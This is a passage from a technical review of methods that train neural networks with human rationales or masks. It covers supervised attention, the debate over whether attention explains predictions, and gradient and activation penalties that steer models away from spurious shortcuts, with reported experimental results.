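|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attention before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change in relevance value | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| Attention after one step | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The cross-entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.40, and the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.71. The KL divergence can reach zero, but the cross-entropy can't go below 0.69 because the target is split between two words. In a real network, the step changes the weights that compute the relevance values, so it also affects other sentences.

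To minimize this loss, a model must divide its attention equally between the marked words as well as keep it inside the mask. Suppose "acting" has a weight of 0.85 and the other three words have 0.05 each. The marked words then have 90% of the attention, but the cross-entropy is still 1.58, because "superb" has far less than its target weight of 0.5. Turning the annotator's marks into a target added the assumption that the two words matter equally, which the annotator never stated.

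The method worked in translation. Liu and colleagues raised BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100, by an average of 2.2 points. The alignment error rate fell from 50.6 to 43.3, compared with 30.6 for the aligner that supplied the targets. Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, instead penalised the distance between attention and alignment, and raised the alignment F1 score from 45.8 to 51.9.

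Mi and colleagues also tried training in two stages. They first trained everything up to and including the attention to match the alignments, then froze it and trained the rest to translate. The F1 score of the alignments was 47.4, still better than without supervision, but BLEU on one test set fell from 35.6 to 28.6. Training both parts together also improved the alignments, but it raised BLEU to as much as 37.0.

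Transformers have many attention heads, each with its own weights, so a loss can supervise only a few of them. *Supervised Visual Attention for Simultaneous Multimodal Machine Translation* (2022), which supervises attention to image regions, describes work from 2019 that trained a single head on word alignments. That head aligned words better than existing aligners, and translation quality did not drop significantly.

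In classification, *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) brought back human rationales. Its network estimates how likely each sentence is to be a rationale, and gives likely ones more weight when it classifies the document. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) found that people rated explanations from networks with supervised attention higher than explanations from networks without it. This is evidence that the explanations were more plausible, but by then researchers disagreed about whether attention weights described what the networks used.

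### Whether attention explains a prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They reasoned that faithful attention should agree with other measures of importance, and that different attention should lead to a different prediction. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged only 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews was about 0.65. The correlation was probably lower in the recurrent networks because their internal vector for a word also contains information from the words around it.

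Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks and left everything else alone. In one negative review, the highest weight was on "waste". They found another set of weights that put more weight on "was" and gave the same output, a 1% probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this output by only 0.006. There were exceptions. When a network recognised diabetes in a patient's hospital record, changing the attention weights did change the answer, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

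Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network computes its attention weights with parts that it learned together with the rest. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each review, doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. They therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions as an original network with different attention. With $p$ for the predicted probability, $a$ for the attention weights and $b$ marking the original network's values, the loss for two classes was

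$$L = |p - p_b| - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,a_b)$$

On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention was very different. The differences in attention were smaller, however, than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching review by review.

The new attention was also less useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights from each network to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. On the anaemia dataset, one of the four tested, the different attention worked just as well.

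The loss above is an attribution loss with the sign reversed, since it pushes attention away from a target without changing the predictions. If a network can satisfy this loss, it can probably also move its attention onto the words an annotator marked and keep using the same evidence. The sentiment classifier of Ferreira and colleagues seems to have done roughly this. An attention weight of zero doesn't remove an unmarked word's influence, because the vectors for neighbouring words contain information from it.

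Wiegreffe and Pinter also recommend first checking whether a network needs attention. When they fixed all the attention weights to be equal, the F1 score on two news datasets fell by less than 0.01, so supervising attention there would probably achieve little. For predicting diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

They conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, were more negative. They chose only tasks where attention correlated with other importance measures, but their experiments with people still led them to reject attention as a way to increase trust and reliance. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. Even if attention is a poor explanation, a loss on attention could improve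 a model's predictions, and several groups tested that.

### Whether human rationales improve the model

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and had three people label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. When annotators labeled a post hateful or offensive, they highlighted the words that justified the label, on average about 5.5 words in a post of 23. To build the attention target, Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' highlights and passed the averages through a softmax, the function that produces attention weights.

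In the four-word example, suppose all three annotators mark "superb" and one marks "acting". A plain softmax gives "superb" 0.44 and leaves almost a third of the target on the two unmarked words. Dividing the averages by a small number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax sharpens the target. At a temperature of 0.2, "superb" gets 0.95. For normal posts, which had no marks, the target was the same for every word.

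The largest model was BERT, an early transformer trained on English text. Supervising its attention raised accuracy from 69.0% to 69.8%, or about 15 more test posts classified correctly. The effect on bias was clearer. Among posts that mention a particular community, such as women or Muslims, the AUC for telling toxic posts from normal ones rose from 0.762 to 0.807, combined over ten communities. Mathew and colleagues attribute this improvement to the community names that annotators included in their rationales. Other researchers had tried to reduce the same bias by penalising models for giving importance to such names.

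Supervision raised the F1 score between the five most attended words and the annotators' marks from 0.37 to 0.51 in a recurrent network, but the same kind of loss lowered it from 0.50 to 0.41 in BERT. BERT's map from LIME, a perturbation method, also became slightly less plausible. BERT still classified slightly better and more fairly, so closer agreement with the annotators can't explain those gains.

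In later work on hate speech, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) criticises earlier attention supervision for neglecting fairness between demographic groups. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) objects to the usual practice of reducing several annotators' judgements to one majority label and one rationale, because people can reasonably disagree about what is hateful and which words make it so. A single rationale mask treats the evidence chosen by a minority of annotators as irrelevant.

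### Gains on unfamiliar data, and a control

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) tested the method on more data and with a better control. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" contradicts "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator's explanation of this pair supplied the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". Models often learn a shortcut, because they can predict many of the labels from the second sentence alone.

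The loss was the squared difference between target and attention in BERT's last layer, and it worked best on three of the twelve heads. With about 550,000 training pairs and 25 training runs, accuracy changed as follows:

| Test set | BERT | With supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, same source as the training data | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| SNLI-hard, pairs a model gets wrong from the second sentence alone | 79.4% | 80.2% |
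| MNLI, other kinds of text (matched set) | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| HANS, pairs that defeat simple rules of thumb | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| ANLI, pairs that people wrote to be difficult | 31.8% | 31.4% |

All the gains were statistically significant, but the drop on ANLI was not. Stacey and colleagues also shuffled the targets, so that training still constrained attention but no longer directed it to the right words. Accuracy fell to 89.5% on SNLI and about 71% on MNLI, which is below the model without supervision, so the content of the annotations mattered.

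Supervision also affected layers other than the one with the loss. Supervising all twelve heads raised the share of attention on the first sentence and the marker after it from 23% to 51% in the last layer, and from 31% to 54% in the layer before. The effect barely spread between layers in Ferreira and colleagues' classifier, so how far it spreads seems to depend on the task and the set-up. A model that draws on both sentences is less able to use the shortcut, which fits the larger gains on SNLI-hard and HANS. The gains are still small for more than half a million annotated pairs, and a stronger model, DeBERTa, gained only 0.1 points on SNLI.

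### Rationales that omit needed words

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) investigated why gains were so often small. When they gave BERT only the human rationales, its accuracy on MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages, rose from 68% to 74%, so the rationales did contain useful information. The benefit disappeared once about 40% of the rationale words were removed, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On two other datasets, the model needed more than 90% of the rationale words.

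For 26% of the MultiRC rationales, BERT gave the wrong answer when it saw only the entire rationale, and in about a quarter of these cases it would have been right with the full text. An example from FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, shows how this can happen. The claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator left the sentence that names its actual owner, the Wanda Group, out of the rationale, which makes it much harder to tell that the claim is false.

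Such omissions also distort a cross-entropy target, which gives every unmarked word a share of zero.

Carton and colleagues changed how a model learns from rationales. They started with a pair of networks, in which one selects words and the other answers from the selection. With ordinary supervision, this pair scored 67.0% on MultiRC, slightly below plain BERT at 68.1%. The researchers then penalised missed words more than extra ones, selected whole sentences, and let the second network see all the text with the selected parts tagged. The best of 72 versions reached 71.2%. The gain was 1.3 points on FEVER and an insignificant 0.4 on e-SNLI, the version of SNLI with human explanations. Training only on rationales that led BERT to the right answer brought no gain or made results worse.

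With tagging, the second network can still use words that the first did not select, so there is no longer a guarantee that the answer depends only on the selected words. Carton and colleagues gained accuracy partly by giving up that guarantee.

### Six losses on shifted data

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, compared six losses on three kinds of attribution map and tested the models on data from other sources. They trained sentiment models on short film reviews (SST) and tested them on longer film reviews (Movies) and on reviews of products (Amazon) and restaurants (Yelp). For natural language inference, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy for sentiment and F1 averaged over the classes for inference. The ranking loss penalises a marked word only if it scores below the highest-scoring unmarked word.

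| Map and loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribution loss | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input times gradient, ranking | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Map from a trained explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

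No loss gave a statistically significant improvement on the familiar data, so testing on that data alone would not have shown which one to choose. The losses differed widely on the shifted data, where the ranking loss was among the worst for sentiment and the best for inference.

The largest gains should be treated with some caution because each figure averages only three training runs. The standard deviation on Movies was 6.8 points without an attribution loss and 2.0 with the absolute error on attention, so part of the benefit may have been fewer bad runs. The baseline for natural language inference was also weak. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, BERT reached 72% on MNLI after training on the same sentence pairs, which left less room for improvement.

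Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which someone edits an input to change its meaning. A model passes only if it gets the original and all the edited versions right. For film reviews, the pass rate rose from 73.9% to as much as 81.8%. For inference, it rose from 16.8% to at most 19.3%, and the model trained with the ranking loss that had done so well on MNLI scored 16.2%. That model did better on new kinds of text but was no better at handling changes in meaning.

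Much of the benefit does not require marking every review. Joshi and colleagues trained models with general lists of sentiment words instead of individual rationales, using absolute error on input times gradient, and accuracy was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on Movies. This is almost the same as with individual rationales, and agrees with the 2010 finding that automatic rationales worked as well as human ones. The lists did less well on artificial tests of particular skills, where only one of the models trained with them beat the baseline.

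*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes the field's results as heterogeneous and cites work in which guidance from rationales did not necessarily help on a new domain. The differences between these experiments suggest that the results depend partly on how complete the rationales are, how much a shortcut was hurting the model to begin with, and whether the loss affects more of the model than the attention weights it acts on.

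### Steering attention without training

A user of a large language model may want it to concentrate on a particular instruction or passage in one prompt, and retraining the model for that would make no sense. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, which changes attention while the model is running. The user encloses part of the prompt in markers such as asterisks, for example the instruction "Return her occupation in json format" after a long biography.

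In selected attention heads, PASTA scales down the weights on everything outside the marked part, then rescales all the weights to sum to one again. If the four weights in the earlier example are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user marks only "superb", cutting the first three to a hundredth of their size gives "superb" a weight of about 0.92. The model's parameters don't change, and the effect lasts only for that prompt. The user supplies the relevance mask when using the model, so the method can't help when nobody knows where the evidence is.

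PASTA also needs access to the model's attention weights, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Even with access, editing the weights is slow. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) points out that this editing is incompatible with FlashAttention, a widely used technique that speeds up attention by never storing the full table of weights. The paper proposes steering the model before it computes attention.

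A model that has to find the evidence itself can still be trained to do so. Language models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. *LongCrafter* (2026) addresses this by generating training tasks from graphs that link pieces of evidence across long documents. To test the trained models, the researchers placed the one document with the answer at position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 among 20 documents. They also measured the attention given to the evidence while the model wrote its answer, averaged over all layers and heads.

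Models trained on this data gave the evidence more attention at every position than models trained on the other datasets compared, including position 20, where the others were weakest. They were also less affected by changes in the evidence's position. The method teaches through examples, so the higher attention results from learning the task, whereas supervised attention optimises attention directly. An average over all heads can't show which heads affected the answer. The position test is more direct, because moving a document changes where the evidence is without changing what it says.

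## Penalties on the importance of irrelevant inputs, from 2017

Supervised attention needs a target for every word, including the relevant ones, but people can often identify only some of the irrelevant inputs. A radiologist can be sure that a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray is not evidence of pneumonia without being able to say exactly which pixels of the lung are. A penalty loss needs only the irrelevant inputs to be marked, and the model learns which of the remaining inputs to use.

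### The gradient penalty term by term

Most later methods start from the loss in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Ross and colleagues trained networks to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big((1-m_{nd})\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The index $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the parts of the input. The network gives class $k$ the probability $p_{nk}$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for wrong answers. The last is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The middle term is the attribution loss. It adds up the log probabilities of all the classes, measures how fast this sum changes with each part of the input, and squares the result wherever the mask $m$ is 0.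 An example that nobody has annotated gets a mask of all ones and adds nothing to this term.

A case with two classes helps to explain these choices. If $s$ is the score for the first class and $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ its probability, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big) = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

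When a model predicts a class with 99% probability, the gradient of that probability is only 1% of the slope of the score, even for an input that determines the prediction. Ross and colleagues therefore didn't try to enlarge relevant gradients. Penalising the gradient of the probability would also have little effect on confident examples, whereas the gradient of the summed log probabilities is still 98% of the slope of the score. They chose log probabilities because these worked best in practice, and found the sum over classes slightly more stable than the predicted class alone. But the sum is flat at $p = 0.5$, so a model whose predictions stay there incurs no penalty, whatever inputs it uses.

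The weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to set in the usual way, by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out data contain the same shortcut, the most accurate value will be one that lets the network keep using it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Changing this value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value left the network doing no better than guessing.

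### Moving a network from one rule to another

The tiny colour images with two valid rules tested whether the penalty could change what a network learns. Each image had 5×5 pixels in four possible colours. In the first class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the second class, neither was true. A penalty on the corners made networks switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included them. Across a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

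A good mask can also reduce the amount of training data needed. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Penalising only the corners had the opposite effect on small training sets, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn, since three pixels can all differ in 24 ways and four corners can match in only four.

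In a test with real measurements, Ross and colleagues joined 100 records of iris flowers to 100 records of breast tumours. Each combined example had 4 flower features and 30 tumour features, and both sets helped predict the class. An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but its accuracy fell to 81% when the flower features were missing from the test set. Networks trained with a penalty on the flower features had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

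On Decoy MNIST, the digits with a grey square in one corner, the penalty on the squares raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level reached on plain digits. In all three experiments, however, the misleading feature was easy to separate from the real evidence, and the mask covered it exactly.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cases without a mask, which they call find-another-explanation. It trains a model normally, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains a new model that has to do without them. If $g_{nd}$ is the gradient of the current model and $A$ the set of marked inputs, each round adds

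$$A \;\leftarrow\; A \cup \big\{(n,d) : |g_{nd}| \ge c\,\max_j |g_{nj}|\big\}$$

The experiments often used $c = 0.67$, which marked 2% to 5% of the inputs per round. On the colour images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing, which indicates there was no third rule. On the combined flower and tumour data, the later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored the accuracy on plain digits, but by the last round some gradients had returned to the squares.

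The procedure produces candidate models, and an expert still has to pick one. Accuracy on data like the training data is a bad guide, because the model that relies on the shortcut may well score highest there.

### Penalties on groups of inputs

A mask over pixels can't separate two kinds of information that the same pixels carry. If every 3 in the training data is red and every 7 is green, the colour of a digit sits exactly where its shape does. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, address this with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Contextual decomposition follows a chosen group of inputs $S$ through the network and splits the output scores into a part $\beta_S$ that came from the group and a part $\gamma_S$ for everything else. The user sets a target $t_{i,S}$ for the importance of the group in example $i$, usually zero, and the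 loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta_S(x_i) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

Since $S$ can be a single pixel or a large region, the loss can penalise the contributions of individual inputs without penalising those of their combinations. One pixel is enough to identify a digit's colour, but recognising its shape takes several, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of randomly sampled single pixels. When they swapped the colours in the test set, accuracy was 0.2% for both an ordinary network and one trained with the gradient penalty, but 31.0% for one trained with CDEP. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the accuracy of a decent digit classifier, so the network still relied heavily on colour.

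The more realistic test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared next to about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. A program located the patches by colour, so nobody had to draw masks. The table gives the AUC averaged over three runs.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, photographs with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
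| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP helped, but only by 0.01 more than discarding the photographs with patches. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate to fit within limited memory, and couldn't try many settings. On Decoy MNIST, where these limits didn't apply, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0% and CDEP raised it to 97.2%.

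CDEP also improved accuracy on film reviews with planted words. In one version, "the" appeared only in reviews of one class and "a" only in reviews of the other. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 57.8% without the penalty and 68.2% with it. In another version, "he" and "she" indicated the class in about 2% of the sentences, and CDEP raised accuracy on test sentences with these pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%.

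The target importance doesn't have to be zero. In data on whether defendants reoffend, Rieger and colleagues used the loss to increase the importance of race and its interactions with other features. The share of black defendants whom the model wrongly classed as likely to reoffend fell from 47% to 39%, compared with 44% when they withheld race from the model. For white defendants it fell from 22% to 20%. Other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups, and a model can't correct for that without race as an input. A mask that marked race as irrelevant would therefore have been a mistake here, at least by this measure of fairness.

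Contextual decomposition has the advantage of needing no gradient of a gradient, but this doesn't always make training faster. On Decoy MNIST, one pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1 with CDEP, which also used the most memory. CDEP saves time mainly when training changes only the last layers of a network, because it can then skip the gradients of the earlier layers.

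### Words that matter only in context

Names of social groups are a harder case, because they are neither relevant nor irrelevant in themselves. Hate speech often mentions such groups, so classifiers learn to treat the name as a sign of hate. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, give the example of a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred of "black against black" in Africa, which a BERT classifier flagged as hateful. They compiled a list of 25 group names from the most influential words in a simple classifier and penalised their importance wherever they occurred:

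$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x\setminus w)\big], \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_{w\,\in\,x\cap G}\phi(w)^2$$

$G$ is the list and $s$ is the score for hate minus the score for no hate. The importance $\phi(w)$ is the drop in $s$ when padding replaces the word $w$. To remove the effect of any particular context, this drop is averaged over many versions of the sentence in which a language model has rewritten the nearby words. A name therefore gets a larger penalty if it raises the score in every context than if it does so only next to an insult. This approach is the reverse of the one for coloured digits, but both aim to let an input count only in combination with others.

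Kennedy and colleagues trained on 24,353 posts from Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and separately on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They then tested for false alarms on *New York Times* articles that contained the names and that they assumed were free of hate speech. Each figure averages ten runs.

| Method | F1, Gab | Accuracy on news | F1, Stormfront | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
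| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalty without averaging over contexts | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| Penalty with averaging, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Penalty with averaging, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

A classifier that never reported hate would score 100% on the news articles, so those columns are useful only alongside the F1 scores. For the model trained on Gab, the stronger penalty cut false alarms from 22% of the articles to 10%. Deleting the names also cut false alarms, but it reduced detection of actual hate speech more. The penalty without averaging performed much like deletion on Gab, which suggests that keeping the combinations matters. The F1 scores varied by two or three points between runs, so the small gain at $\alpha = 0.1$ could be due to chance.

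The importance of other words also changed. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by average importance, and "poisoned" rose 357. One list applied to the whole corpus, so annotators did not have to mark individual posts.

### An expert who corrects the explanations

People can provide a list or mask of irrelevant inputs only after they notice the problem. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) has a user look for such problems during training. In explanatory interactive learning, the model repeatedly picks an example, predicts its label and shows an attribution map. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that region, and training continues with the correction.

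The correction can take two forms. The user's marks can produce counterexamples, copies of the image with the same label in which the marked region has random or substituted values. Or they can define a penalty. Schramowski and colleagues moved the penalty of Ross and colleagues from the input to the last convolutional layer, whose values $h_{nd}$ have the gradients that Grad-CAM uses:

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \sum_n\sum_d\Big((1-m_{nd})\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2$$

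The factor $c_k$ compensates for classes of different sizes.

On small pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners, test accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one counterexample per image and to 85% with three. The penalty on input gradients also gave 85%. Counterexamples enlarge the training set but work with any kind of model.

The main application was detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. The researchers used a camera that records many wavelengths to photograph discs cut from healthy and infected leaves. A network told the two apart with 99% accuracy, but its Grad-CAM maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently when the leaf was infected. A plant scientist decided that the background was never a valid reason, so the mask exempted only the leaf from the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy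 fell to 95%, and the maps highlighted the leaf and often the disease spots.

The fall would be expected if the network had lost a shortcut that also worked in the test data. To check this, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value. When they used the average of the background, accuracy was 81% without the penalty and 87% with it. When they used the average of the whole image, accuracy was 50% without the penalty and 82% with it. The penalty improved accuracy both times, but the size of the improvement depended a good deal on the replacement value. For ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. The infected tissue was easiest to recognise at wavelengths that those photographs don't record, so the network had less information about the infection to use instead.

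The interaction was mostly simulated. In the benchmark tests, a program supplied perfect corrections, and the plant scientist gave one rule for the whole dataset. In a separate study of 106 people, participants trusted an accurate model less when its explanations pointed to the wrong pixels, even though its predictions were the same.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways of correcting a model and measured how much importance different attribution methods gave to the squares in Decoy MNIST after each correction. The last column gives accuracy on the clothing pictures with squares, where a network trained without any squares reached 89.1%.

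| Training | Input gradient on the square | Grad-CAM on the square | LIME on the square | Accuracy, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 89.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 78.6 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 76.7 |

Each of the first two penalties nearly eliminated the square's importance in the map it targeted and reduced it less in the other maps. Those other maps still improved, unlike most of those for the sentiment classifier of Ferreira and colleagues, and accuracy improved too. The network with the penalty on input gradients classified digits as well as one trained without squares, so the 32.1 that LIME still gave the square is probably due more to LIME than to the network.

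Friedrich and colleagues also found that the penalty on input gradients needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares. It worked even when they switched it on after 50 passes through the data, when the network already depended on the shortcut. On a collection of skin photographs, the six methods generally moved importance away from the coloured patches, but none raised accuracy.

### Clean gradients in deep networks

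These successes came from fairly shallow networks. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, tested deeper ones on medical images. They added letters to the corners of 5,232 chest X-rays of children, "ABC" for healthy and "XYZ" for pneumonia, and added a different string for each of the five grades of arthritis to 8,260 knee X-rays. After training, they swapped or shuffled the strings, which should not change the performance of a network that ignores them.

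Their own method penalises activations, the values that the layers compute on the way to the answer. In a convolutional network, each layer's activations form a grid that still corresponds roughly to places in the image. If $A^l$ is the sum over all the feature maps of layer $l$, and $D_l$ shrinks the mask of irrelevant pixels to the size of that grid, the targeted activation penalty is

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert D_l(1-m)\odot A^l\big\rVert_1$$

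where $L$ is the number of layers and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. Before shrinking the mask, the method widens it by one pixel on each side, because a cell also responds to pixels next to its own. The usual activation function outputs zero for all negative values and is flat there. Pushing the activations over the letters down to zero therefore also removes the gradient that would pass through them.

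The table shows two of the network and task combinations. The chest results are F-scores, where higher is better, and the knee results are average errors in grades, where lower is better.

| Training | Chest, DenseNet-121, usual letters | Chest, letters swapped | Knee, VGG-16, usual letters | Knee, letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without letters | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
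| No penalty | 0.994 | 0.426 | 0.000 | 1.587 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.994 | 0.429 | 0.275 | 1.167 |
| Activation penalty | 0.941 | 0.945 | 0.399 | 0.587 |

The gradient penalty failed in some tests but worked with VGG-16 on chest X-rays, where the F-score was 0.936 with the usual letters and 0.928 with swapped ones. For DenseNet-121, the best $\lambda$ found in the search was 0.0000001, so the penalty had almost no effect.

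The knee result for VGG-16 is more troubling, because the gradient penalty largely removed the letters from the saliency map without stopping the network from using them. In the extended version of the paper (2023), Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the letters' area fell within the quarter of the image with the largest input gradients. The penalty reduced this from 66% to 2%. But in the last layer they examined, the letters were still entirely within the most active quarter, and shuffling them quadrupled the error. Replacing one string with another is a large change, so a network can be insensitive to small changes around each training image and still give different answers for "ABC" and "DEF". Later work therefore extends penalties to a neighbourhood of each image.

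The activation penalty is also fast, because ordinary training already computes the activations. DenseNet-121 processed 11.6 batches per second without a penalty, 12.0 with the activation penalty and 3.0 with the gradient penalty, which also doubled the memory needed. Finding the best settings for another deep network on the knee images took 4 hours of computing instead of 50. However, the method suppresses everything in the marked region, including any real evidence beneath the letters. Zhang and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ on validation images with altered letters, and making such images requires already knowing the shortcut.

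To reduce the annotation work, they generated the masks with a second network, the teacher. They trained it on images without letters, using as little as 1% of the training data, and marked as irrelevant the pixels where its gradients were lowest. On the chest X-rays, networks trained with these rough masks were hardly affected by swapped letters and did better than the teachers, whose F-scores were 0.869 with 10% of the data and 0.668 with 1%. On the knee X-rays, only one of three networks remained accurate, and it was still somewhat sensitive to the letters.

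### Satisfying the penalty with a flatter model

A penalty on the absolute size of a gradient is small both for a model that ignores the shortcut and for one that responds weakly to everything. In the case with two classes, suppose the score for the correct class is 4 and its slope on the shortcut is 1. The penalty is $(1-2p)^2 \times 1^2 = 0.93$ and the cross-entropy is 0.02. Dividing all the model's scores by ten reduces the penalty to 0.0004 without changing the predicted class or the shortcut's share of the total gradient. The cross-entropy is the only term that penalizes this change, and it rises to 0.51. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the scaled-down model has the lower total loss, 0.51 against 0.95, but with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ it has the higher one, 0.51 against 0.11.

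Ignoring the shortcut and using other evidence would be better still, but training may not produce that result. On the coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues also tried a penalty on expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients. The network reached exactly 10% accuracy, and only when the penalty was strong enough to make it give the same answer for every image. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the letters on chest X-rays with a stripe. With the gradient penalty, DenseNet-121 had F-scores of 0.51 with the usual stripes and 0.52 with swapped ones, compared with 0.94 for a network trained on clean images. It no longer depended on the stripe, so its two scores alone would have suggested success, but both were too low for the network to be much use.

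Keeping the two loss terms about equal, as advised, limits this problem but doesn't remove its cause. Later losses for photographs penalise the share of importance outside the mask, so shrinking all gradients together doesn't reduce the penalty. Counterexamples also avoid the problem because they are labelled, and a model that gives weak or constant answers gets them wrong too.

### Shortcuts that nobody marked

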